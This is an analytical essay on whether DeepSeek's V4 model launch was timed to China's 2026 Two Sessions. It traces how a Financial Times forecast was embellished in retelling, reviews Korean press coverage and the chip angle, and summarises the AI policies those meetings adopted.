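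These are all claims about the effect of the launches. A planned display would require someone to have planned it.

Four Chinese companies, Unitree, Noetix, MagicLab and Galbot, performed with their humanoid robots at the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve show. A state body chose the performers and the date was fixed, but the companies also had commercial reasons to take part. ChinaTalk reports that their robots sold out within minutes of the show. Agibot, another large robot maker, was not in the gala and staged its own.

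By contrast, no report on the four model launches mentions an official, an instruction or a meeting that set a date. ByteDance demonstrated Seedance with a family video for the Year of the Horse, and Alibaba mentioned Qwen's use at the Winter Olympics, which were under way in Italy. Neither company mentioned the government or the Two Sessions in its announcements. This is only weak evidence that officials didn't ask them to time the launches, since a company would be unlikely to advertise such a request.

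The regulators' conduct is stronger evidence on whether the government directed the launches. China's market regulator responded to the coupon campaigns by warning against destructive competition. The internet regulator penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 543,000 pieces of AI-generated content that was misleading or lacked the required label. Premier Li Qiang urged the "scaled and commercialized application" of AI, which supports using the technology but does not address when to release it. ChinaTalk describes the result as mixed messages that companies may find hard to follow. Different agencies can want different things, so this does not rule out a private request from one of them. But the government appears to have been reacting to a commercial scramble rather than directing it.

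The launches were also poorly arranged to showcase Chinese AI. Zhipu and MiniMax released competing coding models on the same day, and ByteDance's most impressive product was unavailable to foreign users. An organiser who wanted attention would probably have spread the releases out.

V4 missed the holiday. A mid-February release would have had the same commercial reason as the other New Year launches. By early March the holiday audience would be back at work, so anyone who thought DeepSeek had chosen the new date deliberately needed another reason for it, though an ordinary delay could also explain the date.

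## The report that V4 would come out for the Two Sessions

The Financial Times offered the Two Sessions as a possible reason for an early March release. In *DeepSeek to Release Long-Awaited AI Model in New Challenge to US Rivals*, its reporters Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu wrote that V4 would come out the following week, before the meetings began. PYMNTS dates the story to Friday 27 February 2026. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives the 28th. Both dates would be right if the story went online on Friday evening in America, when it was already Saturday in London and Beijing.

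### What the sources said and what the newspaper added

The Financial Times cited two people familiar with DeepSeek's plans. According to PYMNTS, they said that V4, a multimodal model that generates text, pictures and video, was coming. They also said DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to make the model run well on their newest chips. TechNode credits the release date to the same people, and Taibo's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026) gives the date as "next week".

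PYMNTS attributes the link to the Two Sessions and the remark about a national champion to the newspaper itself, not to its sources. The newspaper also wrote that DeepSeek's run of minor updates since R1 had let Alibaba and other Chinese rivals win some of the demand for cheap open models.

The reporters needed a source inside the company or close to it to learn of the planned launch, but they could have noticed on their own that it would fall just before the Two Sessions. If an insider had told them that Liang chose the week because of the meetings, this would have been a bigger story than the launch itself, and they would probably have attributed it. The short summaries by TechNode, Taibo and Digital Today omit the meetings, which would be odd if a political motive had been the main news. Still, the sources may have mentioned the meetings, and the newspaper may have repeated the point without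 attributing it.

PYMNTS's description of the launch as "timed ahead of" the meetings is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone planned the launch around the meetings or only that it would come before them. Taken literally, "next week" and "ahead of" the meetings left two working days for the launch, Monday 2 and Tuesday 3 March. A launch on either day would have given delegates and journalists something to talk about from the start, as R1 had the year before.

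These two people were the only sources for the March date. Reuters also had two sources on V4 that week, but it reported that people had expected the model around Lunar New Year, and it did not mention March or the Two Sessions.

### Prerelease access for Chinese chipmakers

Virginia Business carried a Reuters story about early access to V4, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), on 26 February, a day before the Financial Times report. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks with the model, but had not shown it to Nvidia or its American competitor AMD. Developers of major models usually share them with both companies before launch, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. According to the fuller text in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest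 AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not reply.

Chipmakers want this access because a model's speed on a given chip depends partly on kernels, small programs that control how the chip carries out each operation. A model with a new design often needs new kernels. A chipmaker that receives the model early can write and test them before the launch, so its customers get good performance from the first day. Otherwise the model may still run, but it will cost more to operate until engineers finish the new kernels.

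DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, gives an example of what such work can achieve. V4 is a "mixture of experts", so it sends each token to only a few of its many specialised parts, or experts. The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel to the right experts and back. In a simple program, the chips wait while the data travels. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups, so that one group can calculate while the data for the next is on its way. This made ordinary use 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong existing programs, and some delay-sensitive tasks up to 1.96 times as fast.

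DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and published the code for the version that runs on Nvidia's CUDA platform. Nvidia's customers could use software that DeepSeek itself had tuned for their chips, so Nvidia's exclusion did less harm.

This supports the view in *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, that withholding the model "may be more symbolic than significant". Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the effect on Nvidia and AMD was "minimal" because most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models. He added that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to adapt software to a chip from months to weeks.

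Open weights also limit how long a head start can last, because any chipmaker can download the model on launch day and start working with it. vLLM is an open-source project that makes software for running models. Its *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* records a later V4 model running on a single AMD chip on 2 October, six weeks after that model's release.

Huawei had more to gain from the access and the time it gave to prepare, because far fewer developers use its software than use CUDA. According to The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek*, The Information reported in April that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed large orders for Huawei chips in preparation for V4, citing five people with direct knowledge of the orders. The companies would have had little reason to buy the chips for V4 if they had expected it to run badly on them.

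Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also thought the order mattered. A week before the launch, he said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, which supports letting Nvidia sell more chips in China.

Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek had withheld the model. Bajarin thought the decision was probably part of a government strategy to put American hardware and models at a disadvantage in China, but he was an outside analyst and cited no instruction to DeepSeek. DeepLearning.AI reported that the government had asked Chinese AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. That request gave DeepSeek a reason to work with Huawei even if no official had mentioned V4.

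A senior Trump administration official alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, apparently in breach of American export controls. The official said DeepSeek might remove technical traces of this and publicly credit Huawei's chips instead. If that was true, DeepSeek also had good reason not to let Nvidia's engineers examine the model before release. But the allegation came from one unnamed official, and Reuters did not learn how the official knew.

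None of these motives depends on the Two Sessions.

### How the story changed in retelling

Smaller websites soon turned a few dozen words in the Financial Times into a much firmer story, and some gave V4 an exact release date. AI Scroll's *DeepSeek V4 Ready for Launch* expected the model on 4 March, which it said coincided "precisely" with the opening of the National People's Congress. The congress actually opened on 5 March, and the claim also contradicted the Financial Times, which had put the launch before the meetings. *DeepSeek V4*, an article on the site Skila AI, misdated the newspaper's report to 2 March.

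BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Launch Next Week Promises 50× Cheaper AI* said that DeepSeek had "announced" the release for the following week. The company had made no such announcement, and the information came from two anonymous people.

AI Scroll also made the date look better supported than it was. It claimed that TechNode, citing sources inside DeepSeek, had called a release that week "certain". TechNode's two-paragraph item credits the Financial Times and does not contain the word. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Expected This Week as China's Flagship AI Model Returns* named the Financial Times, Reuters and Yahoo Finance as separate sources, but its own source line shows that Yahoo Finance had carried the Reuters text. Counting the outlets that repeated the forecast would therefore greatly overstate the evidence for it.

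Digital Watch wrote that "analysts say" the timing could strengthen DeepSeek's position, but it didn't name any analysts. Its article and PYMNTS's both end with the same unrelated item, Andrew Ng's view that human-level AI is still decades away, so Digital Watch very likely took its account from PYMNTS. The view it attributed to analysts was probably the Financial Times's own remark about a national champion, repeated secondhand.

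Other sites described the launch as planned around the meetings, rather than just "ahead of" them. Skila AI wrote that it was "timed to coincide with" the Two Sessions, and Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that the timing "isn't accidental." Neither sentence gives a source for the motive. AI Scroll went further and called the model a political message.

The claims about chips grew in a similar way. The Financial Times's sources had said that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Chinese chips, which concerns how well the finished model runs. Training is much more demanding, and a company can do it on a different make of chip. Dear Hueman's *DeepSeek V4 Is Coming Next Week* (2026) nevertheless called V4 the first major frontier model "built entirely on domestic Chinese hardware". AI Scroll reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained it mainly on Huawei and Cambricon chips. Reuters had reported only that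 an American official predicted DeepSeek would make such a claim, and the prediction concerned Huawei alone.

AI Scroll was also unreliable on the model's design. It presented a memory technique called Engram as the key to V4's million-token context window. DeepSeek's technical report attributes V4's efficiency with long texts to new forms of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other. The report mentions the research behind Engram only as something to explore in future models.

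Better-known publishers also dropped some of the original caution. On 3 March, The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026) combined the Financial Times and Reuters stories and said that the decision to withhold V4 from American chipmakers "is believed to be" part of a government strategy. Reuters had attributed this opinion to Bajarin, who had said "likely".

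The commission's bulletin of 2 April still described V4's release as imminent. It said DeepSeek had been "teasing" the model since January, although the forecasts had come from anonymous sources. It also cited the Financial Times as reporting that DeepSeek had "purportedly relied on" Huawei and Cambricon chips, which suggests much more than optimising a model for them. "Purportedly" shows some caution, but a member of Congress could easily have concluded from the bulletin that V4 no longer needed Nvidia.

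### How accurate the report was

The Financial Times report was right about Huawei and wrong about both the date and the kind of model.

| Claim in the report | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| V4 would come out in the first week of March | The two sources | DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April |
| V4 would generate pictures and video as well as text | The two sources | The April preview was a text model |
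| DeepSeek had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips | The two sources | Huawei announced "full support" on the day of the preview |
| The launch would come ahead of the Two Sessions | The newspaper | It came six weeks after they ended |
| The meetings could further establish DeepSeek as a national champion | The newspaper | No launch took place to test this |

The Huawei claim is the best supported, because Reuters reported the cooperation from its own sources and Huawei then confirmed that its chips would run the model. Gordon adds that DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price later in the year, as Huawei produced more of its new Ascend 950 chips. His account of the launch does not mention Cambricon. He also writes that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend chips, but the Ascend tests in the technical report support only the narrower claim that DeepSeek had software that worked well on them.

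The sources made a serious mistake in describing V4 as multimodal. In its technical report, DeepSeek said it was still working on adding multimodal abilities to its models. On 21 August, almost four months after the preview, it released the first V4 model that could interpret images. Caixin's *DeepSeek Enters the Multimodal AI Race with Experimental Vision Model* (2026) called this a step beyond the company's text-based models. According to DeepSeek's description, reproduced on Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, the company took the design of V4-Flash, added visual components and trained it further. Even this model was for understanding images, whereas the Financial Times had described one that could produce pictures and video.

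A delay explains the missed date more easily than it explains this error. DeepSeek may have dropped the feature, or the sources may have confused V4 with another project. The same two people supplied the date, so their mistake about the product makes the date somewhat less credible. They were right about Huawei, which counts somewhat in the date's favor, although Reuters had already reported Huawei's early access by then.

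The remark about a national champion was a suggestion about what might happen, so the missed launch did not disprove it. *DeepSeek V4*, a later ChinaTalk article, argues that DeepSeek did become China's national champion in language models and that this status held back its research. If so, the company gained that status without releasing a model at the Two Sessions.

### Why the missed date does not rule out a plan

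The two sources could have been right about DeepSeek's intentions even though V4 did not come out for the Two Sessions. DeepSeek certainly had a plan for mid-July and missed that date too, as Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版发布 智能体基准测试远超V4-Pro预览版* (2026) noted. If the July date had reached the public only through anonymous sources, many people would probably have concluded that the sources had made it up.

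How much the March failure should count against the sources depends on how often DeepSeek misses its own dates. Suppose a reader thought at the end of February that the odds of a real plan to release V4 that week were 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and that V4 had almost no chance of appearing that week without one. If DeepSeek misses half of its planned dates, the failure lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The figure would be 78 percent if DeepSeek misses nine dates in ten, and 29 percent if it misses one in ten. These numbers are only illustrative. DeepSeek's public record is too short to show which miss rate is right, but it missed the one date it is known to have set for V4.

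DeepSeek was willing to release V4 unfinished, since it released the model in April as a preview. If its overriding aim had been to release V4 before the Two Sessions, it could have put out an earlier preview in March, provided it had a version good enough to show. It did not, which suggests that the model was still too rough or that the occasion was not worth the risk.

In its notice of 24 April, DeepSeek asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for news and said that statements from other channels did not reflect its views. The notice did not explain what had happened in March. These remarks could have been aimed at the people who spoke to the Financial Times, the websites that embellished the newspaper's story, or unrelated rumours.

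## How Korean and other press read the planned date

Korean newspapers followed V4 closely in early 2026, but they wrote mostly about chips, prices and competition. Of seven articles on DeepSeek that four Korean outlets published between February and April, only one mentions the Two Sessions, and it does not discuss V4's release date. But all seven were in English, and Korean-language columnists may well have made the political argument missing from them.

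### Korean coverage from February to April

The Asia Business Daily's *The World Is Stunned by a 15-Second Chinese AI Video*, from 19 February, came closest to treating V4 as part of a national display. It discussed the coming model alongside ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and the humanoid robots of the Spring Festival Gala, and reported forecasts of a second "DeepSeek shock". It recalled that a year earlier Unitree's robots could do little more than wobble and wave props. It also cited the Financial Times's view that China's government support makes up for much of America's lead in private AI investment.

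That article, written for Lunar New Year, didn't mention Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which had come out three days earlier, or the Two Sessions, which were two weeks away. It predicted that V4 would cause a shock, partly because of Engram, the memory technique that DeepSeek later left for future models.

A week later, The Asia Business Daily relayed the Reuters story about early access to V4 in *DeepSeek Keeps Latest AI Model "Undisclosed" to U.S. Chipmakers Like Nvidia*. It kept the word "likely" in analyst Ben Bajarin's view that the move was part of a government strategy, and described that strategy in its own words as an effort to rely less on American technology and build up China's chip and AI industries.

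Hwang, a reporter at the Korean technology site Digital Today, gave almost the same explanation for DeepSeek's work with Huawei and Cambricon when he summarised the Financial Times forecast. He did not name anyone who held this view. His summary said V4 was due in early March and linked it to chips, but did not mention the Two Sessions.

Digital Today covered the Two Sessions in March in *China formalises 2030 semiconductor self-reliance strategy*. The article described large planned investments in chips, power grids and computing, and said the spending on computing was meant to support the success of cheap, efficient models such as DeepSeek's. It carries a photograph from 9 March, after V4 had missed its reported date, but does not mention the model's absence. A journalist who thought V4 was supposed to be a showpiece of the meetings would probably have mentioned the missed release.

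When the preview came out in April, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI 'V4'* treated it as product news, covering coding scores, the million-token context window and DeepSeek's emphasis on lower costs. The only outside source, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, thought that independent labs such as MiniMax and Zhipu were vulnerable because internet platforms could reach users more easily. He also thought that most users would barely notice the difference between models.

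Financial News' *Jensen Huang's 'Worst-Case' Scenario Becomes Reality* (2026) took a more alarmed tone. It covered V4 running on Huawei's Ascend chips, a prospect Nvidia's chief executive had warned about shortly before. Korea Economic Daily's *DeepSeek Cuts V4 API Input Prices to 1/40 of List*, from the last days of April, attributed DeepSeek's discounted prices to Chinese chips, government support and distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

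| Article | Date in 2026 | Main subject | Mentions the Two Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily | 19 February | Seedance 2.0, robots and a second "DeepSeek shock" | No |
| The Asia Business Daily | 26 February | Early access to V4 for Chinese chipmakers | No |
| Hwang, Digital Today | Around 1 March | The forecast for V4 and its Chinese chips | No |
| Digital Today | 9 March or soon after | China's investment in chips and computing | Yes, but not V4's date |
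| The Asia Business Daily | 24 April | V4's abilities and cost | No |
| Financial News | 25 April | V4 on Huawei's chips and the effect on Korea | No |
| Korea Economic Daily | Late April | V4's price cuts | No |

### What Korea had at stake

Korean journalists had good commercial reasons to focus on chips. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data quickly. Their HBM sales depend on how many AI processors customers buy and which memory the processor makers use.

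After R1, people had already asked whether cheap Chinese models were bad for this business. DeepSeek put the cost of training at just over $5.5 million, and if other labs could also manage with fewer processors, they would need less memory. But cheaper AI also attracts more users, and serving them takes more processors. In The Korea Times' *Is China's DeepSeek blessing or curse for Korean chipmakers?* (2025), experts expected more uncertainty for the two companies but thought HBM demand would stay strong.

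Investors seem to have taken a similar view of V4. Digital Today's *DeepSeek V4 shock money pours into China AI beneficiaries* reported that the launch coincided with a recovery in American technology shares, and that the market expected continued spending on AI data centres to help Asian chipmakers' earnings.

China's effort to make its own chips is a slower threat. In its March article, Digital Today expected China's new computing centres to keep up demand for advanced memory for now, but Korean companies could lose part of the Chinese market if China became self-sufficient in integrated circuits. An industry official told the site that Korean suppliers of chip materials, parts and equipment had little time left to respond. A successful V4 on Huawei chips could therefore help or hurt Samsung and SK hynix, depending on whose memory the chips used.

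Korea also buys AI chips, and has built most of its AI infrastructure around Nvidia's. Financial News reported that analysts thought Korea might have to adjust its plans if the world no longer had a single standard. Some thought the effects on data centres, software and power demand could remain limited for now. That seems fair, since V4 also ran on Nvidia's chips and no Korean company had to replace anything to use it.

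The Korea Times (2025) cited a 2023 government survey that found only 1,961 Nvidia H100 processors in Korea. Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of the same generation in 2024, nearly 250 times as many, and Tencent and ByteDance each ordered about 230,000. At the price the newspaper quoted, 20,000 H100s would cost around 1 trillion won, or 50 million won each. With so few chips, Korean developers had an obvious interest in any lab that could get more out of fewer chips.

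The South Korean government is also running a programme to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies can build other products. Digital Today reported in January that three of the five shortlisted teams, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, had passed the first evaluation. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold, and Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest search company, failed the government's test of originality. The science ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it reopened the competition, and Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs entered.

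Korean companies can use V4's open weights for free, which weakens the economic case for a domestic model. But the programme's judges care whether a team has built its model from scratch, so no contestant could adapt V4 and submit it. A government that wants its own model for independence would also be unlikely to accept a Chinese substitute, however good.

Korean editorial writers drew much the same lesson from several Chinese launches. In January 2025 The Korea Herald's *DeepSeek upends AI* (2025) presented R1 as an opportunity for Korea to catch up if the government and large companies were willing to invest. Financial News published *China's Rapid AI Advance Shows South Korea Cannot Rely on Semiconductors Alone* (2026) in response to Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis had given 57 points, only three fewer than the best model available.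 Neither editorial appeared near a meeting of the NPC.

### National strength and industrial policy

The political interpretation of the March date came mainly from outside Korea. Apart from the Financial Times's remark about a national champion, the fullest version appeared on AI Scroll, an anonymous website. AI Scroll said many people saw the timing as a strategic move to show the world China's self-reliance in AI, but it did not name any of these people.

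Deepika Giri, head of AI research for the Asia-Pacific region at the market intelligence firm IDC, made a better argument for the same view in January 2025, about the burst of Chinese launches around R1. She told Fortune (2025) that it was hard to say whether the companies had timed their models for Chinese New Year, but she thought China needed to reinforce its position in technology, given America's new president and Stargate, a very large American investment in AI data centres. Giri distinguished China's motive from the companies' choice of date, which most of the websites writing about V4 a year later failed to do.

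Releasing V4 during the Two Sessions would have been a risk for an official who wanted a display of strength. Korea Economic Daily reported that critics found the model fell short of expectations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions from many subjects, V4-Pro answered 37.7 percent correctly, compared with 44.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That is a respectable score for an open model at such a low price, but foreign journalists could have spent the week writing about how far China was behind.

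Another political interpretation is that V4 would support the year's industrial policy. The 2026 meetings approved a five-year plan in which AI features heavily, and a new model that ran on Chinese chips would have been a convenient illustration of that plan. In April, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES made a version of this argument that did not rely on the March date. Its article *How DeepSeek V4 strengthens Huawei's role in China's AI stack* described V4 as joining software, chips and policy in a single system.

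Kim (2026), in *China's Leading AI Firms and Government Agencies*, gives a Korean account of how such policy works, based on reports by Korean research institutes and brokers. Artificial intelligence first appeared in the Government Work Report in March 2017, and a national plan followed four months later. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then turned the plan into lists of products. Since 2025 the main targets have concerned adoption, and the State Council wants AI systems to reach a penetration rate of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

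Kim illustrates the approach with a factory in Guangdong where an AI inspection system saved 1 million yuan a year. Officials with targets like these need factories and offices to use AI. A good, cheap model helps them whether it comes out in March or April, so the industrial policy gives them reason to welcome V4 but little reason to care which week it is released.

Government support for DeepSeek does not point to March either. Korea Economic Daily mentioned local electricity subsidies for data centres that use Chinese chips. It also mentioned tax breaks for DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, as an officially recognised high-technology enterprise, a status many Chinese technology companies have. These benefits give DeepSeek a financial reason to use Huawei's hardware and stay on good terms with officials, but they are available all year.

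### Chips and competition

There is much more evidence for the interpretation that Hwang and the other Korean journalists preferred, that V4 would show what Chinese chips could do. On the day of the preview, Huawei announced that its newest Ascend chips, the 950PR and 950DT, would support V4, Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Financial News reported that the Chinese chipmakers Hygon and Moore Threads also announced support for V4.

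This could work as an advertisement for Huawei even without the best chip. In an interview cited by Financial News, Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei conceded that Ascend chips were a generation behind American ones, but said that connecting many of them could make up the difference. Huang of Nvidia agreed that a country with plenty of energy could use more chips to compensate for weaker ones. A well-known model running on Ascend lets customers check whether this approach works.

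TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed reports that the advance orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent totaled hundreds of thousands of chips and that demand had pushed up Huawei's chip prices by about 20 percent.

But if DeepSeek mainly wanted to advertise Huawei's chips, April was a better month than early March, when the chips would have been even harder to get. In the same article, TrendForce noted that The Information's forecast of a mid-April launch closely matched the rollout of the Ascend 950PR. Supply was still short in April, and DeepSeek warned that it could serve V4 only at limited capacity until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large numbers of its 950PR "supernodes", clusters of chips that work together as one machine.

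The remaining interpretation is that V4 was an ordinary launch in a crowded market. The crowding was already clear from the February launches. Malay Mail (2026) reported that DeepSeek's rivals hoped to draw attention away from V4 as well as guard against another surprise. ByteDance's Doubao gave away digital red envelopes with cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan (about $1,288), according to The Information.

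Digital Today reported in April, citing the Wall Street Journal, that DeepSeek had fallen behind after repeatedly delaying major updates. On 2 March, two days before the Two Sessions opened, the Asia Society (2026) published a discussion of Chinese AI one year after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Its introduction listed DeepSeek among five companies with new flagship models, although DeepSeek had not yet released V4.

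A company in this position wants to release its model as soon as it is good enough. That would explain a launch in early March or late April equally well. On this commercial interpretation, nobody picked the week of the Two Sessions, so there is no choice to explain. The interpretation also fits DeepSeek's steep discounts after the launch. Within three days, the company had cut the price of V4-Pro input to one fortieth of the list price, as companies do to win customers back.

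Still, some Chinese officials also time announcements to catch public attention. ChinaTalk observed that regulators had learned to issue new rules and penalties around Lunar New Year, when the audience was largest. So it is not absurd to suspect a political motive behind a date, though these regulators, like the companies, chose the holiday.

### Testing the date as a signal

Calling the March date a signal implies that someone was sending it to someone else. DeepSeek might have wanted to please Chinese officials, the government might have wanted to impress foreigners, or Huawei might have wanted to reassure customers. Commentators on V4 rarely specified which they meant. The differences matter because DeepSeek could please officials with a private demonstration and no public launch, while foreign developers would notice an important open model in any week of the year.

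DeepSeek aimed the actual launch at both Chinese and foreign users. Digital Today reported that the company announced the preview on its WeChat account, and The Asia Business Daily reported that it also did so on X. Both are normal channels for reaching customers, so it is hard to identify a political audience from them.

A launch date is also weak evidence of a company's ties to the state if almost any company could easily choose it and benefit from it. Moving a launch by a few days is easy, and with thousands of journalists in Beijing, even a company with no ties to the government might want to do it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company close to the state would launch in the week of the Two Sessions 30 percent of the time, and an independent one 20 percent of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that DeepSeek was close to the state should raise that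 estimate only to 60 percent after seeing such a launch. The shift will be small whenever both kinds of company have similar reasons to choose the date.

Hitting the date would have harmed DeepSeek more if it had released a model that was not ready, or held back a finished one while rivals took its users. There is no sign that it did either for the meetings. It did apparently accept a long delay for the sake of Chinese chips. TrendForce relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek could have released V4 earlier but had spent several months adjusting and rewriting it with Huawei and Cambricon.

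The months DeepSeek spent learning to use Huawei's chips are better evidence of its priorities than any launch date, because a company indifferent to those chips would not have spent that time on them. This does not prove that DeepSeek was acting for the state. American export controls make Nvidia's best chips hard to obtain in China, and a company that expects this to continue has a commercial reason to learn to use Huawei's.

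On 26 April Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, discussed the chips behind V4. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*, it attributed the late release to the work of integrating the model with Ascend, and presented this as a strategic shift towards China's own chip industry. This favourable explanation of the delay is the closest thing to an official interpretation of V4's timing. The account may simply have been trying to make a disappointment look better. If so, the episode shows how easily a commentator can find national purpose in a schedule after the fact.

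Korea Economic Daily took the account's statement that domestic computing power supported V4 as evidence that DeepSeek had trained the model on Chinese chips. The statement could just as well refer to running the finished model, which is all that Huawei's announcement established.

Commentators would probably have found a political meaning in almost any date. They linked R1 to Trump's inauguration and V4 to the Two Sessions. If DeepSeek had met its mid-February date, they could have linked V4 to the Spring Festival Gala, as The Asia Business Daily had already done in an article that grouped the model with the gala's robots. They could have linked a late-July launch to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Huawei had exhibited an Ascend supernode the year before. They would have called V4 a sign of China's strength on any of these occasions, so their saying so about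 the first week of March doesn't suggest that DeepSeek chose that week for political reasons.

The argument about chips depends less on the release date. Hwang and Financial News wrote eight weeks apart, one before the missed March launch and one after the actual release, and both treated V4 as a step away from American hardware.

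## What the Two Sessions of 2026 decided on AI

The move away from American hardware was already government policy when the Two Sessions opened on 4 March 2026. On 12 March the NPC approved a Government Work Report, a budget and a five-year plan that support Chinese chips, more computing power and open-source AI.

### AI Plus and open-source models

Most of the AI policy in the Government Work Report belongs to the AI Plus programme. In *Report on the Work of the Government*, Li (2026) promised faster adoption of AI agents and devices with built-in AI, large-scale commercial use of AI in important industries, and support for open-source AI communities.

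The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, submits its own report to the NPC each year. According to its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), the open-source policy is meant to help developers share models, tools and datasets. The NDRC also plans national centres for testing AI applications on a small scale, and wants faster progress on AI laws and on preventing security risks. By its count, large AI models had more than 600 million users in China at the end of 2025, and daily queries had grown 30-fold during the year.

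Kim traces the phrase "AI Plus" to the Government Work Report of March 2024, two years before the 2026 sessions. The State Council (2025) expanded the idea into a detailed programme in a document dated 21 August 2025, more than six months before V4's reported release date. Kim also describes a related plan for manufacturing, with 2027 targets that include three to five large models in deep use across the sector, 1,000 industrial agents and 100 high-quality datasets. A cheap open model would help with all of these, but the first target suggests that officials expected to rely on several models rather than on DeepSeek's alone.

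The five-year plan mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*, but none of its 20 main indicators measures AI separately. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy, which the government wants to raise from about 10.5 percent to 12.5 percent by 2030. The plan also sets a target of at least 7 percent annual growth in research and development spending, the same as in the previous plan.

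Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, forecast at a press conference on 6 March that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China details 2026 policy mix to bolster growth and innovation* (2026). Kim reports that the State Council had already set a target of 10 trillion yuan for 2030 in its AI plan of July 2017.

### Chips and computing power

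Li listed integrated circuits first among the emerging industries to develop, ahead of aerospace and biomedicine. The NDRC wants breakthroughs across the entire chip production chain. AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* reports that the plan also calls for high-performance AI chips, the software to support them, and research on new model designs. A popular model that runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips gives developers a reason to try the company's software.

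Li announced new projects to build very large clusters of AI chips and to plan them together with the electricity supply. He also wanted closer monitoring and better distribution of computing capacity across the country.

In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a forum edited by Costigan and Webster, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that American export controls on advanced chips are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it already has. The plan's main tool for this is a national network that pools computing resources and sends work to them. Schaefer also points to closer oversight of local governments and to businesses' use of cloud services, which lets them share machines instead of each buying their own.

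DeepSeek had a similar aim when it programmed V4 to calculate while data was still travelling between chips. But engineers anywhere would want this saving, so DeepSeek had reason to pursue it even without a five-year plan.

### What the money is for

In its March article, Digital Today reported that China had assigned about 1.77 quadrillion won to chips and AI infrastructure. This appears to be the sum of two figures in the article, 1.3 trillion yuan in ultra-long special bonds and 7 trillion yuan for power grids and AI computing, converted at about 213 won to the yuan. Chinese officials announced both amounts, but most of the money is for other purposes.

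The special bonds are long-term government debt for a set list of purposes. The Ministry of Finance's budget report (2026) assigns 800 billion yuan to major national strategies and to security in key areas. Another 250 billion subsidises consumers who trade in old cars and appliances or buy digital devices, and 200 billion helps businesses replace equipment. The remaining 50 billion is for other uses.

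Some of the 800 billion yuan may well go to AI or chips, since the NDRC's priorities for it include technological self-reliance and industries of the future. But they also include farmland, underground city pipes, transport along the Yangtze and higher education, and the NDRC does not give AI's share. The amounts were unchanged from 2025, when the government issued 1.3 trillion yuan of special bonds and put 800 billion into 1,459 major projects.

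In Digital Today's article, Wang Guochen of Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research interpreted the bonds differently. He thought Beijing was relying on breakthroughs in technologies such as chips to give it the economic capacity to repay its debt. That could be true of some of the strategic projects, but nearly a fifth of the bond money goes to the consumer subsidies.

The 7 trillion yuan figure, which Zheng gave at the press conference, is an estimate of total investment in 2026, so it is even less of an AI budget. According to Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site, he was referring to both government and private investment, and to the five-year plan's 109 major projects, six infrastructure networks and other key areas. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) lists water, power, computing, communications and underground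 pipes among the networks. Xinhua's report on the press conference also includes education and health care in the total.

The mistake is understandable. MLex's *China plans 7 trillion yuan infrastructure push to support AI economy* (2026) mentions AI in its headline, but the article says the money is for infrastructure and public-service facilities, including AI computing.

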